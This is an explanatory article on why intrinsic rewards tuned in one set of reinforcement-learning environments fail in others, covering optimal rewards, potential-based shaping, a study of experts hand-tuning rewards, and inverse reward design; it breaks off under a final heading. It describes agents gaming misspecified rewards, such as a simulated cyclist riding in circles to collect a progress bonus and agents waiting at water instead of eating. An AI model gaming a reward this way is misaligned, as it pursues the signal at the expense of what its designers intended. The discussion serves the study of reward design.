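# Why intrinsic rewards tuned in one set of environments fail in others

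## How a reward is tuned to a set of environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Designers often add intrinsic rewards, which are given for things other than the goal itself, such as visiting unfamiliar places or handling objects. They do this because programs with the extra rewards end up doing better at the goal. Designers mostly choose intrinsic rewards by testing several versions in some set of environments and keeping the one with the best results. That version sometimes works just as well in other environments, but sometimes it fails because the behaviour it rewards no longer leads to the goal.

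### One reward for the designer, another for the agent

The agent is the program that acts. At each time step, it is in some state of its environment, takes an action and moves to a new state. The dynamics are the rules, often probabilistic, by which actions change the state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The learner is the algorithm, together with its settings, that produces a policy from a sequence of rewards.

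Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the dynamics, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each move from state s by action a to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards along the agent's path, with later rewards counting for less:

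G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Standard practice uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) shows how these two uses can be separated, with the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about wins. One signal per game is very little to learn from, so the designer might also reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen. The program then learns from both wins and queen captures, but the designer still evaluates it only by its wins.

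The designer's objective is whatever the designer ultimately judges the agent by, which in this example is winning. When evolution takes the designer's place, the objective is called fitness. An extrinsic reward encodes the objective directly, as the reward for a win does. The reward for the queen is intrinsic because it is there to help the agent learn or act well. In nature the distinction is less clear, because even eating and sex only predict reproductive success, some more closely than others.

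### The optimal reward

That last point comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, who turned the choice of a reward into an optimisation problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already put the definition into words and tried it on two small simulated worlds, one of them with an agent that had to drink before it could eat. In symbols, the optimal reward is

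best r = arg max over r in 𝓡 of 𝔼[F(h)], with E drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), E⟩

A is the agent, including its learner, memory and way of representing the world. 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, and P is a distribution over environments. The agent spends its whole lifetime in an environment E drawn from P, with a reward function r from 𝓡, and h is the history of everything it observes and does in that lifetime. F assigns h a fitness. The optimal reward function is the r with the highest average fitness over environments drawn from P and chance events within them.

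Because h covers the agent's whole lifetime, a reward's score depends on how quickly the agent learns as well as on how well it behaves after learning. The discount factor is a setting of the learner and does not appear in F, so an agent that discounts future food is still scored by the total amount it eats.

Singh and colleagues require 𝓡 to include the reward that equals fitness. The best reward in the set can therefore never score below it, and any reward that scores above it must reward something other than fitness. In their account, this is how play and exploration evolved to be enjoyable. The search over rewards captures what stays the same across environments, while the learner still has to learn what is regular within one lifetime, such as where the food is.

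The optimal reward can change with the agent, the set of candidate rewards or P, and an environment with zero probability under P has no effect on the average. In practice the search is also incomplete, so it produces a tuned reward, which is the best one that a person or process found for the tuning environments.

### The boxes experiment

The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, and the six possible layouts are the tuning environments. A closed box always holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat in that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step; otherwise it is hungry.

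Singh and colleagues used a Q-learning agent. It keeps a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future return from each action in each state, and updates one of them after every step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state and occasionally acts at random.

Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, regardless of the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of these rewards in simulated lifetimes of 10,000 steps. They scored each one by the average number of meals the agent ate under the best learning settings they found for that reward, so the search fitted the rewards to the learner as well as to the grid.

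The best reward function overall gives the agent 0.7 when it is satiated with both boxes open and 0.3 when it is satiated with only one open. It also rewards a hungry agent for opening boxes. A half-open box earns 0.2 if the other box is open and 0.1 if the other is closed, while every other hungry state earns between −0.05 and −0.01. The best reward function based only on fitness gives 0.7 for being satiated and −0.005 for being hungry, and the agent ate fewer meals with it.

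In a second version, each lifetime ran for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no reward could raise fitness during that time. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. This difference was enough to make the agent keep opening boxes while they were empty, so it had already learned how to move between them when the food appeared. An agent with the purely fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at step 10,000.

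With the winning reward, the agent runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from both, while with the fitness-based reward it mostly stays beside one box and waits for it to close. Running is better because the walk between the boxes takes fewer steps than a box takes to close, which is ten on average. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running the better strategy.

Some of the losing rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the winning reward did. They rewarded box-opening so highly that agents skipped meals to do it, and the search eliminated them because the agents ate less. But the search could eliminate an excessive reward only if it reduced eating in the tuning environments.

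### Where the formula leaves behaviour open

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per meal and b per box opened. In the tuning environments, every box holds food, and the agent eats it on opening the box. A policy that produces n meals then earns n(1 + b), so every positive b ranks policies in the same order, by number of meals. Measuring meals therefore gives no reason to prefer b = 0.2 to b = 0.5, except that one value might make a particular learner a bit faster, and a search would then choose it for speed.

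Now add some empty boxes that the agent can open every 2 steps. Opening those earns b/2 per step, against (1 + b)/10 per step for the full ones. The empty boxes win when

b/2 > (1 + b)/10, that is, 5b > 1 + b, that is, b > 1/4.

At b = 0.2, full boxes earn 0.12 per step and empty ones earn 0.10, so the agent keeps eating. At b = 0.5, full boxes earn 0.15 and empty ones earn 0.25, so an agent that maximises its reward spends all its time on empty boxes and eats nothing. The two rewards performed identically during tuning, but here they lead to opposite extremes on the designer's measure of success.

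The second version of the real experiment did include empty boxes, but never beside full ones. While the boxes were empty, there was no food anywhere, so opening them could not mean missing a meal. The search therefore never tested the reward in environments where opening an empty box could mean missing one.

### What can change, and what can go wrong

A distribution shift is a difference between the tuning environments and those where the designer later uses the reward. The empty boxes are an example of the simplest kind, in which the agent encounters states or objects that were missing during tuning.

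The dynamics of an environment can change while its objects stay the same. If the boxes in the experiment closed much faster, waiting beside one would work better than walking between them. The winning reward would still be more than twice as large for a meal with both boxes open as for a meal with one open. That difference might keep an agent walking when it should wait, depending on the closing rate, and the search covered only one rate.

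There is direct evidence that the best reward also depends on the learner. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) put an agent on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Each time the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions the next worm was 8 steps away. A reward for worms alone often gives no guidance to an agent with a shorter horizon. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current state, which made it search systematically, and tuned the weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At some depths, the tuned reward improved performance as much as two extra steps of planning. From depth 8 on, it brought no improvement,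 because the reward for worms alone already produced optimal behaviour.

Any of these shifts can cause either of two failures. The policy that collects the most reward in the new setting may do poorly on the designer's objective, as happens for the agent with b = 0.5. Or that policy may do well on the objective, but the agent fails to learn it.

Singh and colleagues give a clear example of a learner missing the optimum, on the same corridor grid but with the worm invisible until the agent stands on it. Their agent could plan ahead without limit, but it treated its current observation as the full state of the world. It therefore could not remember which corridors it had just checked, and it learned to predict food wherever it had found food before. With a reward of 1 per worm, which matches the designer's goal, the agent ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at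 random ate 60.5. The best reward they found put a weight of 0.989 on actions not taken recently and 0.147 on eating, and it raised the average to 408.7.

Those weights compensate for the planner's poor memory. In the same setting, Sorg and colleagues measured a planner that remembered which corridors it had checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful planner ate 0.075 with its best tuned reward. If the planner with the good memory were given the same weights, 0.989 and 0.147, the novelty reward would have no forgetting to compensate for, but it would still make up most of the total reward.

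It matters which failure a designer is facing, because a better learner would help the forgetful planner, which needs a memory, but make the agent with b = 0.5 worse. That agent would eat perfectly well if it learned too poorly to discover the trick with the empty boxes.

### Bonuses that cannot move the optimum

Added rewards can change which policy is optimal, though one class of them has been proven not to. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly, instead of riding to the goal.

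Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this defect. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Then add to the task reward R the bonus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping gives an agent a bonus for moving to a more promising state and a penalty for moving back. Every policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it.

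Jenner and colleagues present a short proof that adds up the discounted bonuses along a path of T steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the path is infinite, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore shift the return of every policy by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

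The recipe sets the potential to b while an empty box is open and to 0 while it is closed. Opening the box earns the agent γb. When the box closes one step later, the agent loses b, which is a loss of γb when discounted back to the moment of opening. The two cancel, so the agent goes back to the full boxes even at b = 0.5.

*Robusta* (2021) reproduces the full wording of the theorem, which includes a converse. For any bonus of another form, there are some dynamics and some task reward under which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. A bonus for each box opened is of another form, so an environment must exist in which it does harm, even though it did none in the tuning environments. Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing certain moves are impossible does not widen the choice of safe bonuses, provided the agent's actions can determine which of the possible next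 states it reaches.

Potential-based shaping prevents an added bonus from making the optimum wrong, for any dynamics and any starting state. This holds for new objects too, as long as their states have a bounded potential. The task reward must remain in place and be correct, since shaping would also preserve a bad optimum. The guarantee applies to the discounted return, which may not rank policies exactly as a count of meals over a lifetime would. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes end after finitely many steps, every final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent gains by finishing in one place instead of another.

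The theorem does not guarantee that a learner will find the right optimum. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, given the same experience, a Q-learner with the bonus makes exactly the same updates as one without it whose initial table has Φ(s) added to every entry. The bonus amounts to a first guess at the values, and a poor guess can greatly slow learning. If the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. Bahrpeyma's review finds much less theory on whether shaping makes a task easier to learn than on whether it keeps the optimum.

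Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a limited learner may need a reward that changes which policy is optimal. Their forgetful planner got stuck while already following the best policy under its faulty model. Only a lasting change in what it pursued got it unstuck, and potential-based shaping cannot make such a change because its influence fades as learning proceeds. The rewards that help a limited learner most can therefore fall outside the class that the theorem covers.

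*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes two attempts to add a bonus without changing the optimal policy. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any bonus that depends only on the current transition into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can still change the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the bonus during training so that it reaches zero by the end.

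## Hand-tuned rewards in the Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Most designers tune a reward by hand instead of searching through thousands of candidates. They write one, train an agent with it, watch what the agent does and change the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 surveyed reinforcement learning practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports the same for all eight autonomous driving papers whose authors described their process by email.

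Booth and colleagues then tested how well such rewards work when the learner or the layout changes. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld from Singh, Lewis and Barto's 2009 experiments on optimal rewards.

### The world and its four-number rewards

The agent lives on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with some internal walls. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water is in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It relieves hunger for one step. Thirst sets in with probability 0.1 per step and lasts until the agent drinks at the water.

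The designer's objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back.

A reward in this world is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when hungry but not thirsty, c when fed but thirsty, and d when fed and not thirsty. The objective corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Singh, Lewis and Barto's best reward, for a version without a time limit, was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty.

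Booth and colleagues call the combination of a learner and an environment a learning context. Let M be the score on the designer's objective, D a large set of contexts, and D₁ the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

𝔼[M | r₁, D₁] > 𝔼[M | r₂, D₁] and 𝔼[M | r₁, D] < 𝔼[M | r₂, D]

Under this definition, r₁ is overfit if it beats r₂ where the designer tuned it but loses to r₂ overall. The definition covers changes of learner as well as environment. It is also relative, so a reward can do reasonably well everywhere and still count as overfit because a better one exists.

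### Changing the learner

For the largest experiment, each of the four numbers could take one of nine values between −1 and 1. Booth and colleagues excluded rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained a Q-learning agent with each one for 2,000 episodes and repeated this ten times. They counted fed steps from the first episode, so slow learning lowered a reward's score.

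They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves a Q-value) and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if they match no more often than chance. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. It was 0.11 between learning rates 0.25 and 0.05. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that the two rankings put about 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

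Some of this disagreement may be noise. Averages over ten runs are imprecise, which pushes a rank correlation towards zero even when the true rankings match. But Booth and colleagues also retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times each, and the differences remained. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] in the same world, the agent was fed for 87,000 to 102,000 of the 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. That is roughly 47 fed steps per episode compared with 6.

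A plausible reason is that the agent has to learn values of much larger magnitude at γ = 0.99, though the experiment did not isolate this effect. An endless run of −1 rewards has a discounted sum of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the Q-table starts near zero, the agent needs far more updates at γ = 0.99 before its estimates settle, and until then almost any untried action looks better than the ones it has tried.

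One reward in the retests, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], also worked well outside the setting where it had won, a discount factor of 0.99. Booth and colleagues ran 18 tests of whether the best reward for one setting beats the top rewards from another, and it did in 16. Both exceptions involved this reward, which did at least as well as the search winners at a discount factor of 0.5 and clearly better than those at 0.8. It is equivalent to the objective, because multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 gives the same reward, and this change doesn't affect the ranking of policies when all episodes are equally long, as they are here.

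Even so, it did not work well for every learner. At a learning rate of 0.25, it produced 46,000 to 61,000 fed steps, while [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] produced 69,000 to 84,000. Hardly anyone would describe the task with that second reward, because it gives twenty times as much for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty.

Booth and colleagues also compared how 107 rewards written by human participants ranked under four learning algorithms. These were Q-learning; DDQN, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network; and A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. The rankings under A2C and PPO had a correlation of 0.25, and the correlations for the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. With only 107 rewards, most of these correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they are weaker evidence than the first experiment.

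The most extreme case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Over ten runs with it, DDQN averaged 232,055 fed steps out of a million, while A2C averaged 107. In 30 further runs, the DDQN figure fell to between 95,000 and 183,000, as expected for a case chosen because it was extreme, but the gap remained. Of the 107 rewards, the plain [0, 0, 1, 1] worked best for both A2C and PPO.

Rewards don't always overfit to a learner, and other researchers have learned rewards that still work with a new one. But when two algorithms are compared on one hand-tuned reward, the result may mostly reflect which algorithm the designer used while tuning. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learner. Knox similarly advises writing a reward that states the objective, adding any shaping separately, and plotting both returns during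 training so that a designer can see when one rises while the other falls.

### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues also watched people tune rewards. The 30 participants came from four US research universities and had research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning; 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They earned $40, plus $10 for finishing in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the remaining 18 used the 4 × 4 one.

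Each training run used one of 12 possible layouts, chosen at random. The task was to write a reward that works in all of them. To check the final rewards without a learner, Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each reward directly from the rules of the world. They counted a reward as valid in a layout if its policy kept the agent fed for as long as the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did.

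Of the 30 final rewards, 25 (83%) were valid with food and water close together, but only 14 (47%) were valid with them in opposite corners. The learning algorithm did not cause this drop, because even the optimal policies for the invalid rewards fail.

The usual cause was that participants rated each state by how good it seemed to be in it, as 83% did. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and having drunk is better than having eaten, and so chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. Nearly all participants (97%) departed from the plain objective, [0, 0, 1, 1], although every algorithm on offer could learn from it.

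Knox describes the same mistake in driving. If a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash, a drive that crashes after four stretches earns 3, while a parked car earns 0. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that he and his colleagues could check gave the crashing drive a higher return than staying parked.

Many participants also overfit to their learner. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents, at standard settings, on every reward these people had tried. They counted a participant as having overfit if an earlier, discarded reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 fed steps under any of the three algorithms. Of the 22, 15 (68%) had overfit. For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN 138,092 fed steps,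 but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave it 1,031.

This criterion readily counts participants as having overfit. A final reward that is best on average still fails if it loses under one algorithm, and 20,000 steps is only four per episode. The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better there, as the formal definition requires. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over the three algorithms, they found that 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit, which is probably the fairer figure.

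### Why waiting at the water wins

Participant P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], was valid when food and water were near each other but invalid when they were in opposite corners. With food and water far apart, the optimal policy keeps the agent at the water, hungry but not thirsty. P23 had said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water and collect it instead of looking for food.

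A rough calculation, which is not from Booth and colleagues, shows why the switch happens. On the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are at least 3 steps apart and at most 9. Suppose an agent at the water has just drunk and now has two options.

The agent can stay and keep drinking. If it still becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and the next drink ends its thirst, it is thirsty on one step in eleven. Its average reward is 0.5 × 10/11 − 0.05 × 1/11, or about 0.45 per step.

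Or it can make trips to the food. On the way out it earns 0.5 per step. If thirst strikes before it arrives, it turns back, earning −0.05 per step until it drinks again. If it arrives in time, it eats until thirst strikes, which takes ten meals on average. Nine of those earn 1.0 and the last earns 0.5, because the agent is then fed but thirsty. It walks back at −0.05 per step and earns 0.5 for the drink that ends the trip. Averaging over successful and failed trips gives these figures:

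| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving before thirst | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Average length of a trip, in steps | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Average reward per trip | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Reward per step from trips | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step from waiting | 0.45 | 0.45 |

So the agent earns more hand-tuned reward by making trips in the near layout and by waiting in the far one. By the designer's measure, waiting is much worse in both layouts, since even in the far one trips would bring the agent about 45 meals per episode, while waiting brings none.

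By the same arithmetic, if the other three numbers stay fixed, waiting is worth more than the trips once b exceeds about 0.76 in the near layout and about 0.38 in the far one. P23's value of 0.5 lies between the two, so tests in the near layout would never have exposed the problem, just as tuning without empty boxes could not expose the flaw in the box bonus of 0.5. Here a longer walk was enough to cause the failure, without any new object.

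### How far a small grid generalises

Hungry Thirsty is a single tiny world, which Booth and colleagues list as a limitation. Its rewards have four numbers and ignore the agent's location. Its objective is easy to state and measure, unlike those of many real tasks. The experts in the study had an hour with an unfamiliar problem, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a team that works on one robot for a year.

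The dependence on the learner does show up in a larger task. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained PPO on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They varied one reward weight and one learner setting together, pair by pair, over a 100 × 100 grid of values and found that the two depend on each other to varying degrees. They then tuned rewards and learner settings together in four environments. This clearly beat the baselines in two and was competitive in the other two, with little extra computation. But a reward tuned to match one learner may be especially likely to fail with another.

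Hand-tuning rewards is no easier in Lunar Lander. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the game's eight reward weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the return their weights gave each clip, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The difference was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because the groups were so small.

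Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues had earlier tested the score in Hungry Thirsty itself, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). They showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards, many of them from Booth and colleagues' participants, and asked which would train the better agent. The practitioners were right 65% of the time unaided, 93% with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart. The score is a Kendall correlation between the expert's ranking of some episodes and the ranking by return, so it needs no training run. It can only detect errors that affect the episodes in the ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues therefore recommend ranking a varied set, since an expert who ranks 12 episodes from the near layout would have little chance of catching P23's mistake.

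Language models now do much of this trial and error. They write the reward as code, read the training results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that only four of 30 design choices for such systems clearly helped in tests on nine tasks. Most of the 30 had small or inconclusive effects on new tasks or in combination with other methods. A recipe that the researchers tuned on four robot-arm tasks did carry over to others. It outperformed the method it was based on across 21 tasks, even when the tuning tasks were excluded. But that recipe is a procedure for writing a new reward for each task, not for reusing a finished one.

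### Treating a written reward as evidence

All these remedies try to improve the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the agent uses the reward it gets. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the environment in which the designer was working. The key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their true objective, in the tuning environment, which implies nothing about how an agent given the same reward will behave elsewhere.

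The inference works as follows. Describe any path by a list of features φ, such as how many cells of grass or dirt it crosses, and let a reward be a list of weights on those features. The designer has true weights w* and writes down weights w̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the agent's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the tuning environment. The chance that the designer writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

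The product w*·φ̃ is how good that behaviour is by the designer's true weights, and β says how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's prior belief about w. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Weights w therefore become likely if the behaviour from w̃ scores well under w compared with the behaviour other rewards would have produced.

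Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to reach a target while keeping off the grass. The tuning maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer never thought about. No path in the tuning maps crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the agent's belief about it stays at the prior. The agent remains uncertain whether to avoid lava, whereas an agent that takes the reward literally would treat lava as safe to cross because it carries no penalty.

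That uncertainty changes nothing if the agent maximises its average expected reward, because this amounts to planning with the average weights. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it draw samples from its beliefs and choose the path with the best worst case:

best path = arg max over paths of min over sampled w of w·φ(path)

In practice they took the worst case separately at each step, which proved more robust with a limited number of samples.

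The measure was how often the robot entered lava. In the simple version, where each terrain had its own feature, the literal agent drove through lava when that was the shorter way, and the cautious agent reliably went around it. The cautious agent also avoided lava in a second test, where two sensors gave matching readings during tuning but conflicting readings on lava afterwards. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per cell and had no feature for lava. The cautious agent still did well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the raw numbers. When the reward instead relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, both agents did considerably worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

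The same reasoning would help with P23's reward. Suppose the agent knows that P23 tested the reward only in the near layout, and that only b is in doubt. Any b below about 0.76 leads to the same trips in that layout, so b = 0 is roughly as believable as b = 0.5. In the far layout, trips earn about 0.2 per step, while waiting earns about nothing if b is 0, so an agent that plans for the worst case would go and eat.

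Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will matter more than caution alone. Their method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and it fails if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true objective. It also needs a model of how the agent responds to a reward. Their experiments used a nearly optimal planner, but Booth and colleagues' results suggest that a designer's choice of reward can depend heavily on a learner that is far from optimal.

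Booth and colleagues see their expert study as support for inverse reward design, because so many rewards were valid in some layouts but not in others. The study fits the method's main assumption well but its error model less well. That model treats a designer's mistakes as random slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse, but most participants made the same mistake of rating states one by one. Booth and colleagues propose building an agent that corrects for this habit. They also point to a 2021 method by He and Dragan that finds environments where a reward leads to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can revise the reward.

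Later work has loosened some of the other assumptions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to come from a different set than the rewards a designer can write, and requires only a prior and a workable way to approximate the updated beliefs. The framework in *Expectation Alignment* (2024) also rules out optimising the written reward directly. It can express a safety constraint as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, so a designer who remembers to account for lava can set that limit to zero without choosing a penalty.

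## Searched drives tested on a new task and with a reset action

An automatic search avoids some mistakes people make when they write rewards by hand, such as rating states one by one, but it still compares rewards only in the tuning environments. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran such a search on two small tasks. The resulting reward helped on a task that the search had not used. But when agents had a new action that let them collect the intrinsic reward without doing anything useful, they learned less than agents with no intrinsic reward.

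### Rewards from relieving needs

Metoyer's rewards imitate bodily needs such as hunger. The idea comes from an old theory in psychology, which *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) put in mathematical form. An animal's setpoint is the ideal level of its blood sugar, temperature and so on. Its drive is the distance between its current state and the setpoint, and the reward for an event is how much the event reduces the drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that the same food is then rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to an overfed one.

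Metoyer's agents have four needs, and a different event relieves each one. The events are seeing a view for the first time in the episode, picking up an object, dropping an object, and a "toggle", which means opening or closing a door or opening a box. A need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. It has a refill rate g, which is how much it grows per step, and a relief s, which is how much its event lowers it. After each step the new value is

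h′ = h + g − s·e, cut off at 0 and 1

where e is 1 if the event happened on that step and 0 if not. Each need also has a weight w between −1 and 1. The drive is the weighted sum of the squared needs,

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and the intrinsic reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it. If a need has a positive weight, the agent gains when it relieves the need and loses a little whenever the need grows. A negative weight reverses both effects. The agent learns from the sum of this reward and the task reward, and 12 numbers (four weights, four reliefs and four refill rates) define each candidate.

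### The search and its noisy scores

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and objects. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box. The agent earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/T for succeeding at step t, where T is the time limit, and no task reward otherwise. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation, this sparse reward makes DoorKey difficult for classical algorithms.

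Metoyer trained each PPO agent for two million steps and scored each run by its average success rate throughout training. This score, the area under the learning curve, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents that learn sooner.

Metoyer tried 120 candidate rewards with each of two search methods. Random search drew all its candidates at random, while CMA-ES drew ten in each of 12 rounds from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifted and reshaped towards the best candidates after each round. Metoyer trained three agents per task with every candidate. The three best candidates from each method were then used to train new agents on ten fresh random seeds per task (a seed fixes the random choices in a run), and Metoyer kept one winner per method.

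Before any search began, Metoyer pre-registered the study by putting the code, predictions and planned statistical tests in a public, timestamped repository. This lets readers check that nobody chose the tests after seeing the results.

The retraining reversed the ranking of the two methods:

| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
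| CMA-ES, second (kept) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first (kept) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why a score can drop like this. If 100 settings are equally good and each gets only a few runs, some will look better by luck, so the highest score will be an overestimate. The overestimate grows with the number of settings. Rerunning the chosen setting with fresh seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, though it may not be the best setting.

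Luck in the search can explain the drop for CMA-ES but not the rise for random search. Metoyer suggests that differences between the sets of seeds may also have contributed, but did not test either explanation. In the final evaluation, which used 20 more seeds per task, the two kept rewards averaged 0.593 and 0.581 over the two tuning tasks, so most of the random-search winner's lead was also luck.

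### Two rewards that tuning could not separate

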